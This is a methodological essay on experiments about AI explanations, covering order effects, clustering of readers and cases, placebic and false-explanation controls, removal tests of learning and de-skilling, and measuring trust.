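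The new design still has a problem of order. Everyone had the AI phase first and the XAI phase at least two weeks later, with the same images in the same sequence. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that the first reading may have affected the second, but think a large effect is unlikely because doctors remember medical images poorly. Poor memory for the images wouldn't rule out a practice effect. Webcam participants had to calibrate the software and keep their heads still, which was probably easier the second time. A gain of 2.8 points on 16 images is less than one extra correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists, so even a small practice effect could explain much of it.

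The order of conditions may not always matter much. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that it affected diagnostic quality, although radiologists became faster as they got used to the interface. They used three designs, and *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), a reanalysis of their data, gives the number of radiologists in each. In the first, 159 radiologists worked with and without AI in random order and never saw the same patient twice. In the second, 33 read every case in all conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same case. In the third, 35 read 50 cases without AI and then again with it. The AI gave only probabilities, so the study could not test for carryover from explanations.

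### Six readers and three tasks

In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (2025), Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues asked six ophthalmologists to look for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. In task 1 they worked alone, in task 2 they saw the AI's prediction and its confidence, and in task 3 they also saw boxes around suspicious parts of the image. Each task had 60 images, chosen so that the AI was right on 75% of them. The clearest result was about speed, so familiarity with the interface could matter.

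| | Alone | AI | XAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all images | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Accuracy, mild disease | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Seconds per image | 15.2 | 15.9 | 11.7 |

The explanation effect was 2.8 points overall, and Djoumessi and colleagues describe the two accuracies as similar. They claim that explanations helped with difficult cases because, on mild disease, readers did significantly better with explanations than without help (p = 0.0003), while the gain from the AI's prediction without explanations was not significant (p = 0.096). The relevant comparison is directly between the AI and XAI tasks, and that difference wasn't significant either (p = 0.13).

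The readers were about 4 seconds faster with explanations than with the AI's prediction alone (p < 0.0001). The boxes may have shown them where to look, but practice may also have made them quicker by the third task. The paper describes no randomised order or washout period, and it doesn't report whether the images were the same in each task. Reading times didn't fall between the first and second tasks, which is some evidence against a practice effect, unless the readers spent the time they saved through practice on reading the AI's output.

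Three of the six readers co-wrote the paper. They knew what the boxes were supposed to achieve and could see when the boxes were present, so they may have tried harder or trusted the boxes more, even unintentionally. Reporting their results separately from the other three's would have been a simple check. The researchers did no formal power calculation, and with so few readers, one person who sped up a lot could shift the average considerably.

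### Many answers from a few readers

Six readers and 60 images produce 360 answers per task, but the answers are not independent, because a strong reader tends to be right on many images and a hard image tends to mislead many readers. The statistical model Djoumessi and colleagues describe has no term for differences between readers or between images. Their 95% interval for unaided accuracy, 56.0% to 66.0%, is almost exactly what 360 answers from 360 different ophthalmologists would give, so it is probably too narrow for ophthalmologists in general.

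In the invented trial, suppose 50 doctors each read 50 x-rays and average 70% correct, with a standard deviation of 10 points between doctors. Treating the 2,500 answers as independent gives a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 2,500), or 0.9 points. Calculating it from the spread of the doctors' scores gives 10 / √50, or 1.4 points, which is the right figure for generalising to other doctors reading these x-rays.

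Comparing people with themselves removes differences in skill, but people can also differ in how they respond to an explanation. In the 2024 melanoma experiment, the tests of confidence and trust treat 1,714 pairs of ratings from 116 people as independent. At the extreme, if each person had changed all her ratings by the same amount, there would be only 116 independent changes, and the intervals should be √(1,714 / 116), or 3.8, times as wide. The interval for the increase in confidence would then just reach zero, while the one for trust would stay above zero. The number of independent changes is probably between 116 and 1,714, so the p-values are too small, but the increases may well be real. The accuracy tests don't have this problem because they use one score per person in each phase.

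The analysis needs to account for variation between cases as well as between readers. The eye-tracking experiment used only 48 images, in three sets of 16, and a few especially helpful explanations would have raised the scores of everyone who saw them. If the benefit varied between images with a standard deviation of 10 points, the choice of 48 images would contribute a standard error of 1.4 points, however many dermatologists took part. That is more than the 1.1 points implied by the published p-value.

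One way to account for repeated readers is to resample whole readers, rather than single answers, when calculating an interval. Fink and colleagues did this for the 50% of repeat patients that radiologists remembered and got an interval of 42% to 61%. Treating the 198 answers as independent would have given 43% to 57%. A mixed-effects model can handle readers and cases together. In outline, it is

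answer = condition effect + phase effect + reader + case

where "reader" and "case" are each person's skill and each image's difficulty, which the model treats as random draws from larger populations. Researchers should also let the condition effect vary between readers and between cases. The phase effect captures practice and fatigue, but the model can estimate it separately only if the order of the conditions varied. If everyone had the AI in phase 2 and the explanations in phase 3, any split of the difference between the phases into practice and explanation fits the data equally well.

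## Empty, wrong and persuasive explanations as controls

Random assignment can ensure that the AI and XAI conditions differ only in the explanation. But an explanation gives reasons for the advice, takes up time and attention, and can make the system seem competent. If the XAI group does better, any of these could be the cause.

In the invented trial, doctors with heat maps agree more with both right and wrong advice. If the map helped them judge the advice, they should agree less with wrong advice. The map could therefore produce the whole 2-point explanation effect just by making the AI more convincing.

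In 1978, the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues found that people were more willing to grant a small request when it came with a reason, even if the reason gave no information. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) draws on this finding to suggest empty or random explanations as a baseline, although most of the studies it reviewed used a group without explanations. The checklist in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) recommends that every study include a group without explanations, and that studies comparing several kinds of explanation add another control group, such as one given random explanations.

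### Three kinds of control

Researchers can use shuffled or deliberately wrong explanations as well as placebic ones, which carry no information about the decision. A shuffled explanation is a real one attached to the wrong case, or one with its parts recombined at random. A deliberately wrong explanation contains false claims that the researchers chose.

| Control | Example in the invented trial | Alternative account it tests |
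|---|---|---|
| Placebic | The same outline of the lungs on every x-ray | Any explanation would help, because it slows doctors down or makes the AI look competent |
| Shuffled | The heat map from another patient's x-ray | Realistic detail, or a general idea of where the AI tends to look, would help without any information about this patient |
| Deliberately wrong | A map that marks healthy tissue as the reason for "pneumonia" | Doctors don't use the content, so a false explanation would do as well as a true one |

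Suppose the researchers add two groups to the invented trial. Doctors with the placebic outline score 79%, and doctors with shuffled heat maps score 76%. The placebic group divides the explanation effect into two parts:

(placebic − AI) + (XAI − placebic) = (79 − 78) + (80 − 79) = 2 points

Of the two-point explanation effect, one point comes from the presence of an explanation and one from its information. Comparing the real heat map with the shuffled maps gives 80 − 76 = 4 points, twice the explanation effect, because some of the shuffled maps drew doctors' attention to the wrong part of the lung. Researchers who used only the shuffled control would therefore count the harm done by the false maps as a benefit of the real one. They also need the condition with AI but no explanation.

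Dividing a small effect into parts makes each part harder to detect. With the usual standard deviation of 10 points, reliably detecting a 1-point difference requires about 1,570 doctors per group.

Some controls rule out only one of the other possible causes of an effect. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), an experiment on hiring decisions, the AI's reasoning appeared word by word before its conclusion. Participants who saw no reasoning watched an animation with the message "AI is thinking" for as long as the brief reasoning took to appear. This controls for the delay but not for the impression that the reasoning makes.

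Researchers can also ask how much the information in an explanation could help before they measure how much it does. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) calls the first the explanation's theoretical value and the second its behavioural value, which is the difference in people's accuracy with and without it. If a heat map has no theoretical value, any gain in accuracy must come from something other than its information. If its theoretical value is high but people do no better with it, they may be failing to use what it shows.

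### Chess puzzles and pension ages

Two experiments at the University of Tulsa compared informative explanations with placebic ones and with none. For the first, reported in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) recruited people on Mechanical Turk to solve chess puzzles. The puzzles involved forks, which attack two pieces at once, and pins, which stop a piece from moving without exposing a more valuable one. In up to ten practice puzzles, participants who made a wrong move saw the AI's recommended move. One group saw only the move. A second group also saw a placebic explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous." A third group instead saw the move with what the researchers call an actionable explanation, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." Everyone then tried five puzzles without help.

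Participants earned a higher score for solving a puzzle quickly and in few moves. The average test score was 0.129 with informative explanations, 0.102 with placebic ones and 0.110 with none. For scale, someone who solves a two-move puzzle without mistakes scores 0.129 if they take 30 seconds and 0.102 if they take 48. Scores were significantly higher with informative explanations than with placebic ones (p = 0.024), but not significantly higher than with no explanations.

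These scores describe only the more successful attempts. Shymanski and colleagues discarded puzzles that participants didn't finish, took over five minutes to solve or got wrong more than ten times. That left 208 of 371 test attempts, from 70 of 97 people. The three groups lost similar shares of their attempts, so the filter didn't obviously favour one of them, but the scores wouldn't reflect the benefit of an explanation that helped people finish puzzles they would otherwise have abandoned.

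*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports the second experiment, which was larger and kept all its participants. It divided 189 people from Prolific equally into three groups. Participants chose the age at which a person, or each member of a couple, should start claiming an American state pension to receive the most money over their lifetime. In ten practice scenarios, everyone learned the best ages after answering. The placebic explanations restated that these ages paid the most, while the informative ones gave a reason, such as that people with long lifespans should claim later to get higher monthly payments. Ten test scenarios followed, again without explanations.

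| | No explanation | Placebic | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in the test (years) | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

Informative explanations reduced the error by 0.53 years compared with placebic ones, which was significant (p = 0.0025), and by 0.35 years compared with no explanations, which was not (p = 0.07). People given informative explanations did earn significantly larger accuracy bonuses than either other group. As in the chess experiment, the placebic group did slightly worse than the group with no explanations. That difference could be chance, but it makes the measured benefit of informative explanations larger when placebic explanations are the control.

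Participants' ratings differed much less clearly between the two kinds of explanation. In the pension experiment, people given placebic and informative explanations were equally satisfied with the AI, to within half a point on a seven-point scale (p = 0.048 for equivalence). People rated informative explanations 0.30 standard deviations higher for helping them understand the scenarios, but neither this difference (p = 0.09) nor the test for equivalence was significant. With 63 people per group, the experiment had 80% power only for a difference of about 0.5 standard deviations, so people may have noticed some difference in quality. In the chess experiment, no rating differed significantly between the groups.

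These results don't show that people can't tell an informative explanation from an empty one, because no participant saw both kinds. Someone who rated an empty explanation 5 out of 7 had nothing better to compare it with. The researchers expected any coherent explanation to make people more satisfied, but placebic explanations did not significantly raise satisfaction in either experiment. In the pension experiment, people with smaller test errors gave higher ratings to the practice section and to the explanations' helpfulness. A researcher who relied on satisfaction with the AI would have missed the difference that the test revealed.

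### Faulty reasons for an insulin dose

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that used wrong explanations instead of empty ones. Eight clinicians in China chose insulin doses for 40 cases taken from hospital records, first alone, then with the AI's recommended dose, and finally with the dose and a list of the factors behind it, such as recent blood glucose readings. The phases were at least a week apart. A panel of three specialists supplied the reference doses.

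| | No AI | Dose only | Dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (units of insulin) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Average confidence (1 to 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The error was significantly lower with explanations than without AI (p < 0.01). The plain dose reduced the error by 0.13 units and the explanation reduced it by another 0.12, but neither reduction was significant on its own. He and colleagues infer that the plain dose contributed little and that explanations may sometimes be indispensable. This inference mistakenly compares p-values instead of the conditions, since the two reductions were nearly equal. Everyone also had the conditions in the same order and saw the same cases each time, so practice could account for some of both reductions.

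The researchers then tested whether the mere presence of an explanation would have the same effect. In ten cases, they replaced the third phase's explanations with faulty ones, made by randomly re-pairing factors with their supposed contributions to the dose. Experts checked that none of the results described a rare but plausible patient. The clinicians didn't know about the change. The benefit of the explanations shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for the four junior clinicians.

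This suggests that the clinicians paid attention to the content, since explanations that helped just by being there should have helped equally when they were wrong. But with eight clinicians and ten cases, there were only 80 decisions, 40 of them by junior clinicians. One or two cases with an especially misleading explanation could have produced much of the result. The outcome was also a single score that combined accuracy with confidence, so it can't distinguish a clinician who chose a worse dose from one who sensibly became less confident after noticing that the reasons made no sense.

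Even a clear drop in accuracy would not show how much the information in the correct explanations had helped, because wrong explanations can do harm even if correct ones do little good. Researchers could have measured this by giving another group placebic explanations, such as a statement that the dose reflects the patient's recent records.

### Radiologists and a language model

The effect of a language model's written explanations is harder to isolate, because asking the model to explain its answer can change the answer. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases each, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Each case had a short description and one or two scans, and the radiologists typed in their diagnosis.

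The experiment randomly assigned radiologists to four groups. One group received no GPT-4 output. Some of its members looked things up online, as they might at work, but none reported using a language model. Each of the other three groups saw a different kind of GPT-4 output, which was either a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification of each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

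| Condition | Radiologists | Accuracy of GPT-4 alone | Radiologists' accuracy minus unaided accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 24 | | |
| Diagnosis | 24 | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| List of five | 30 | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

Radiologists given step-by-step reasoning scored 7.2 points higher than those given a plain diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2, p = 0.04). All the groups did worse than GPT-4 alone.

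The 7.2-point difference can't be attributed to the explanations alone, because the two groups got different advice. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases instead of 15. Radiologists followed correct diagnoses about nine times in ten, so one more correct diagnosis could have added up to 4.5 points to their average accuracy. Spitzer and colleagues still found an advantage for step-by-step reasoning in a regression that controlled for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct (p = 0.016). But they found no significant effect when they kept only the cases on which all three versions were equally right or wrong. Accuracy on those cases was 94.0% with the reasoning and 89.6% with the plain diagnosis. These percentages are consistent with a subset of just eight cases, on which even unaided radiologists were right 77.6% of the time, so there was little room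 for improvement.

The plain diagnoses averaged 63 words, the step-by-step explanations 189 and the lists 209. The lists did least for accuracy despite being the longest, so extra text alone probably doesn't explain the gain. However, the lists are an imperfect control for length, because their first diagnosis was right less often and naming several options may have discouraged radiologists from thinking of others.

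The data give little support to the researchers' belief that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists catch the model's mistakes. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with the plain output. With the list, they followed the first diagnosis 80% of the time. When the diagnosis was right but the step-by-step reasoning contained errors, they followed it 94.0% of the time, compared with 90.8% when the reasoning was also right. These last two figures come from different cases, but they don't suggest that radiologists were judging the diagnosis by its reasoning.

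### What written reasoning adds

Spitzer and colleagues give an example in which a woman who has been blind in one eye for years develops pain in it, and scans show a mass in the eye and signs of cancer elsewhere. The supposedly unexplained output names a melanoma of the eye as the probable source and briefly explains why. The step-by-step version gives more reasons but also adds general medical facts, such as that surgeons often remove the eye in severe cases of this cancer. So the comparison is between a short explanation and a longer one with more medical information.

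A radiologist could benefit from such facts without learning anything about why the model chose its diagnosis. She might have done just as well with the diagnosis and a paragraph from a textbook. To find out, researchers could give every radiologist the same diagnosis and randomly assign them to see it alone, with relevant facts that don't argue for it, or with the full reasoning. The difference between the last two groups would show what the argument adds to the facts.

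The printed example also shows why written reasoning may not record how the model reached its answer. The diagnosis comes in the first sentence, and a language model writes in order, so the steps that follow can't have led to that diagnosis. A radiologist who finds a mistake in those steps therefore can't conclude that the model chose the diagnosis for a bad reason.

Fluent reasoning may also persuade people who can't check it. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes an experiment in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care doctors, used an AI tool for skin conditions. Persuasive explanations made laypeople more likely to trust the AI whether or not it was right. When it was right, the explanations improved their accuracy by about 13%. The persuasive effect was much weaker among people with clinical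 training but didn't disappear.

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested for such effects with language models in place of people. They collected 2,730 judgements by two models about forecasts of a household's electricity use. Written explanations did not improve accuracy on any of the five tasks, and a placebic control indicated that the presence of text, not its content, raised the models' stated confidence. Such tests are an inexpensive way to find explanations worth testing on people, but they can't show whether people would respond in the same way.

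### Is it acceptable to show people false explanations?

Shymanski and colleagues consider random, misleading or false explanations generally unsuitable as a baseline, although they see value in studying how people respond to them. One reason to agree is that no hospital would choose between a tool with true explanations and one with shuffled ones, so comparing them doesn't help it decide what to buy. Absurd explanations might also make doctors distrust the tool for the rest of the experiment, and the method requires deceiving the participants.

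But real tools produce false explanations too. In the insulin study, specialists rated only 74.3% of the real tool's explanation items as fully correct, up from 52.5% before the developers built medical knowledge into the explanations. Roughly a quarter of the items were wrong about the factor, the direction of its effect or its size. The rating also measures whether an item makes medical sense, not its fidelity. If the AI lowered the dose for a medically absurd reason, an explanation constrained to be sensible could hide the fault.

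Researchers can avoid inventing errors by using the tool's own, as Spitzer and colleagues did when they left GPT-4's mistakes in place. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) likewise tested written explanations and heat maps in a clinical setting where both the AI and its explanations were imperfect. But natural errors don't occur at random. They may be more common on hard cases, and some combinations of answer and explanation may never occur. In the radiology experiment, no wrong diagnosis came with correct step-by-step reasoning, so we can't tell from the data how radiologists would respond to that combination.

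A compromise is to collect explanations that the tool got wrong and have experts correct them. For the same case and the same advice, researchers then randomly show half the doctors the original explanation and half the corrected one. This measures the harm done by the tool's actual mistakes, without confusing it with the difficulty of the case. As in the insulin study, the cases should come from old records, so that no patient's treatment depends on the answers. Researchers should also tell the doctors afterwards which explanations were false, or the doctors may apply what they wrongly learned at work. If the experiment includes a later test without the tool, researchers have to wait until that test is over to tell them, so the delay before it should be short.

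## The test after the tool is removed

A doctor who gets 80% of x-rays right with a heat map on the screen may have learned to read x-rays better, or she may only be following the map. Her score is the same either way. A removal test, in which she reads x-rays without the heat map, can show whether she has learned.

Franklin separates two kinds of knowledge that a doctor might have gained. Procedural knowledge is the ability to do the task, which a removal test measures directly. Semantic knowledge is factual knowledge she can state, such as which signs point to pneumonia, and researchers have to ask her about it. A doctor may recite the signs and still miss them on a film, or get better at spotting pneumonia without being able to say how.

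Franklin hypothesizes that local and concept-based explanations are closer to nudges, which work only while the tool is there, and that global and counterfactual explanations are closer to boosts, which leave a lasting skill. The removal test also bears on this hypothesis, but his definitions of nudges and boosts overlap. He compares local explanations to "disclosure nudges", which supply relevant information, yet he also describes such nudges as educative. He adds that a boost works only if people are aware of it and want to improve, so a global explanation may teach nothing to a doctor hurrying through a list.

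### Why equal scores don't prove learning

If the doctors in Franklin's example do as well without the tool two weeks later as they did with it, he infers that their capability has grown, because they can now do alone what they previously needed help to do.

Equal scores with and without the tool suggest learning only if the tool helped in the first place. If doctors score 70% at baseline, 70% with a useless tool and 70% without it two weeks later, they have learned nothing. Even if the tool did help, doctors may have kept their higher score because they had more practice. And in a small experiment, a real drop can easily be statistically insignificant and be mistaken for no drop.

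Suppose that all the doctors in the invented trial start at 70% and later take a removal test:

| | Baseline | Test with the tool | Removal test | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XAI condition | 70% | 80% | 74% | +4 points |
| AI condition | 70% | 78% | 72% | +2 points |
| Unaided condition | 70% | 70% | 73% | +3 points |

Both groups that used the AI score 6 points lower without it. The group that never had a tool is the only one whose score doesn't fall, so by Franklin's criterion, those doctors would wrongly count as the ones who learned from the AI.

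A better estimate subtracts the unaided group's improvement, which measures the effect of practice:

learning beyond practice = (group's removal test − group's baseline) − (unaided removal test − unaided baseline)

XAI condition: (74 − 70) − (73 − 70) = +1 point

AI condition: (72 − 70) − (73 − 70) = −1 point

So doctors with heat maps learned slightly more than they would have from practice alone, and doctors with only the AI's output learned slightly less. The explanation's effect on learning is the 2-point difference between these two groups. The comparison with practice alone works only if the unaided doctors read as many x-rays as the others and get the same feedback. If the groups start at different levels, researchers should adjust for baseline scores as described earlier rather than subtract them in full.

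These estimates are imprecise. With 50 doctors per group, a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.6 between baseline and removal test, the 95% interval for the XAI group's 1-point estimate runs from about −2 to 4. Detecting a true 1-point effect with 80% power would take about 1,000 doctors per group.

### Bees and incomes

For *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?*, Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024) asked 1,200 people on Toloka, a site for small paid tasks, to sort photographs of wild bees into three easily confused species. Participants labelled ten photographs alone, then ten with help from an image classifier, then ten alone again. Each set had five photographs that were easy for the classifier and five that were hard.

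The six groups of 200 got different help. One saw only the classifier's prediction, and another also saw its confidence. The other four saw the prediction, the confidence and an explanation. Two of these groups got concept-based explanations, which marked visual concepts as relevant or irrelevant. For the other two, the explanation was the three most similar training photographs that the classifier had assigned to the same species.

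All six groups were more accurate with help than without it, and the explanations brought no noticeable further gain. When the classifier was wrong, people agreed with it at these rates:

| Help | Agreement with wrong predictions |
|---|---|
| Prediction | 47% |
| Prediction and confidence | 52% |
| Concept-based explanations (two methods) | 48% and 45% |
| Example-based explanations (two methods) | 63% and 69% |

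The harm seems to come from the examples rather than from explanations in general. Three photographs of the wrong species may look like good evidence to a layperson if they resemble the bee being identified. However, these rates cover only the photographs that the classifier got wrong, out of a pool of 45, so a few unusual ones could change the rates a lot.

Chiaburu and colleagues also report that users became less uncertain with help, as their measure of uncertainty fell from 0.036 to 0.015. But they calculated it from the spread of participants' answers to each photograph, not from how sure participants felt. If everyone had copied the same wrong prediction, the measure would have shown almost no uncertainty.

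In every group, accuracy was about the same in the final task as in the first. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that explanations don't seem to produce lasting learning. This fits the comparison between groups, as people who had seen explanations did no better afterwards than people who had seen only predictions. It is less clear whether the AI helped or hindered learning, because no group worked alone throughout. Practice might have raised scores while tiredness lowered them. The researchers also removed anyone with fewer than three correct answers in any task, including the last, which could have hidden a loss of skill by excluding some of the people who did worst without the tool.

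In *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI*, Warren, Keane and colleagues (2023) tested counterfactuals, which Franklin expects to act as boosts. In a training phase, 207 people read 40 census records and judged whether the person in each record earned more than $50,000. After each answer, they saw the AI's prediction, which was always right, and a counterfactual explanation. They then judged 40 new records without feedback or explanations.

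One group saw a separate counterfactual for each record. For example, one person would have needed to work 45 hours a week to earn more, and another 62. A second group saw "group counterfactuals", which gave five similar people the same target, such as 50 hours and a bachelor's degree. A third group saw these too, with a hint that the five people belonged together. Repeating the target was meant to make the pattern easier to notice.

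| | Accuracy in the test | Gain over the training phase |
|---|---|---|
| Separate counterfactuals | 81.6% | 1.9 points |
| Group counterfactuals | 83.9% | 4.9 points |
| Group counterfactuals and hint | 83.2% | 3.4 points |

Average accuracy rose from 79.5% in training to 82.9% in the test (p < 0.001), but the three groups did not differ significantly in either their accuracy or their gains. Warren and colleagues do report a significant trend in test accuracy across the conditions (p = 0.013). They ranked the conditions on each of the 40 records, so their analysis treated records rather than people as the independent observations.

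The overall gain doesn't show that counterfactuals taught people anything. Everyone saw explanations and was told the right answers, so feedback alone could have produced the gain. The training records came in clusters of similar people, while the researchers drew the test records at random, so the two sets may not have been equally difficult. Training without contamination from the test phase is a strength of the design, but the design needs another group that gets the same feedback without explanations.

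### The same explanation with and without a recommendation

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) included such a comparison. Participants saw pictures of two meals and chose the one with more of a nutrient, such as fat. Each question depended on one fact, for instance that avocados contain a lot of fat. Each fact came up three times, with different meals: in a pre-test, in a question where participants might get help, and in a post-test without help.

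Every participant went through all the conditions, and the researchers randomly assigned facts to conditions. This limits carryover, because learning about avocados helps little with questions about soy beans. In one condition, participants had no AI and learned only whether their answers were right. In another, they also read the relevant fact after answering. In the third, they had help from a simulated AI that was always right, and this help differed between the three experiments.

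The scores below are "normalised changes" from the pre-test. For someone who improves, this is her gain divided by the largest gain she could have made, so going from 60% to 70% counts as 0.25.

| Help from the AI | With help | Post-test after AI help | Post-test after right/wrong feedback only | Post-test after feedback and fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
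| Both, after the person's own first answer | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation only | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

All three kinds of help improved people's immediate answers. But when the AI gave a recommendation, people learned no more than they did from being told whether they were right. With the explanation alone, they learned significantly more (p = 0.0007), and the result held in a second sample. Learning beyond practice was 0.206 − 0.189 = 0.017 in the first experiment and 0.342 − 0.138 = 0.204 in the third.

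The explanation was the same kind of sentence in each case, such as "Avocados are a significant source of fat". It worked like a nudge when it came with a recommendation and like a boost when it appeared alone, presumably because people then had to think about it to reach an answer. Whether an explanation works as a nudge or a boost therefore can't depend only on its type. People also learned without finding out whether their assisted answers were right, which suggests that the feedback Berger and colleagues emphasise isn't always necessary.

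Separate experiments tested an explanation alone and a recommendation with an explanation, so the comparison between them isn't randomised. The layout also differed, with green arrows pointing to the explanation in one case and to the recommended answer in the others. No participants saw a recommendation without an explanation, so the results don't show whether adding an explanation to ordinary AI advice changes what people learn.

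The content of an explanation may matter too. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), people chose the best exercise for fictitious characters. They answered five questions alone, 14 in their assigned condition, and five more alone. Some saw a "unilateral" explanation, which only justified the AI's choice. Others saw a contrastive one, which explained why that choice was better than the one a typical person would make. After adjustment for scores on the first five questions, people who had seen contrastive explanations did significantly better on the last five than people who had seen unilateral ones.

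Buçinca and colleagues also had a group without AI, so they could estimate learning beyond practice. But they removed participants who scored below 20% or kept choosing the same exercise from the groups with AI, and did not apply this rule to the group without it. This would tend to make the groups with AI look better by comparison.

### Lost skill or missed practice?

In the invented trial, the doctors in the AI group improved by 2 points but would probably have improved by 3 without the AI. The group's −1 point is that difference, not a decline in skill. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which discusses medical training, uses "de-skilling" only for the decay, through long disuse, of a skill that someone already had. An hour-long experiment is more likely to reveal missed practice than de-skilling.

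*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern with logic puzzles. The 124 participants used clues to put six objects in order, first alone, then for 20 minutes with or without access to a simulated AI, and finally alone. Each request to the AI revealed the position of one object and deducted either many or few points. The score was the number of correctly placed objects per minute.

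| | Gain from first to last phase | Beyond practice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.95 | |
| AI at a high cost | 1.66 | −0.29 |
| AI at a low cost | 1.32 | −0.63 |

Every group improved. The group with low-cost AI improved less, but the difference was not statistically significant (two-sided p of about 0.2). In the last phase, that group was as accurate as the others but took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had no AI (p = 0.01).

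Of the 82 people who could ask for help, 33 never did, so the averages may understate how much using the AI affects learning. People who asked scored lower afterwards than people who didn't, but they may have asked because they found the puzzles harder. They also did worse alone than their scores during the AI phase predicted, so an employer who judges skill from assisted work would tend to overrate those who use the most help.

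Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, report larger effects. They gave people fraction problems or reading questions, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and then removed it for the last three. These were the average scores on those three:

| | After using AI | Without AI throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% |
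| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% |

All three differences were significant, but the first is unreliable, so it is best to rely on the other two. In the first experiment, Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with AI could pass simply by asking it for answers. In total, they excluded 3% of the AI group and 26% of the other group, so the people who remained in the other group were probably stronger. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem. In the second experiment, they screened everyone with a pre-test before introducing the AI, and the gap fell from 17 points to 6.

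Part of the gap may also reflect effort rather than skill. Participants could skip problems, their pay didn't depend on their answers, and a skipped problem counted as wrong. In the reading experiment, people who had used AI skipped 8% of the final questions, compared with 1% in the other group. Liu and colleagues reasonably treat this as a finding about persistence, but the scores therefore reflect both willingness to try and ability. Wu and colleagues paid for correct answers in the final phase and found no difference in accuracy. The experiments differ in too many ways to show that pay was the reason, though this would be easy to test.

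The best-known evidence for the loss of established skills comes from colonoscopy. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study in which experienced doctors detected adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of unaided procedures before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. Critics object that the patients differed between the two periods and that only 19 doctors took part. The number of adenomas found per procedure also did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

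This study did not measure the second half of the learning estimate, which is how much doctors who never got the AI changed over the same period. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) recommends introducing a tool to different teams in random order. Teams still waiting for the tool then show how much unaided performance would have changed anyway, for example because cases got harder.

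### New cases, delay and dropout

If doctors see the same x-rays in the removal test, they may remember the AI's answers. Suppose a doctor in the invented trial remembers the AI's answers for one x-ray in ten and repeats them. Her accuracy on those x-rays rises from about 70% to 80%, which adds 1 percentage point to her overall accuracy, as much as the XAI group seemed to learn. Subtracting the unaided group's improvement doesn't remove this error, because those doctors never saw the AI's answers.

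Repeating even one practice problem in the final test can affect the result. In the second fractions experiment by Liu and colleagues, one of the three final problems was identical to a practice problem, and an 18-point gap on that problem alone could have produced the 6-point average difference. Gajos and Mamykina used new meals that depended on the same fact, which is better because participants can't succeed by remembering an answer.

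The length of the delay determines what kind of learning the test can detect. Gajos and Mamykina, Buçinca and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues all acknowledge that they measured only short-term effects. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that lower scores soon after AI use don't establish a lasting loss. The deficit might disappear after a night's sleep or a little practice, and a benefit might disappear just as quickly.

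Franklin's two-week delay would be more informative, but doctors keep reading x-rays at work in the meantime, and some may use another AI tool. Researchers should ask them about this. To measure forgetting, they could test a random half of each group immediately and the other half after two weeks. Testing everyone twice would give the doctors extra practice before the second test.

A longer delay also means more people drop out. Suppose ten of the 50 doctors in the XAI group don't come back, none of whom would have improved. The average gain among the other 40 is then 5 points instead of 4, and the estimate of learning beyond practice rises from 1 point to 2. Comparing the baseline scores of those who left and those who stayed might not reveal the problem, because people with the same baseline can learn different amounts. Researchers can check how much dropout could matter by recalculating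 the result as if everyone who left had gained nothing, which in this example brings the estimate back to 1 point.

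## Measuring trust

In the evaluation phase, researchers ask participants about the AI, including how much they trust it. The field's most common definition of trust is an attitude in which people expect an agent to help them achieve their goals when they are uncertain and have something to lose. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) uses this definition.

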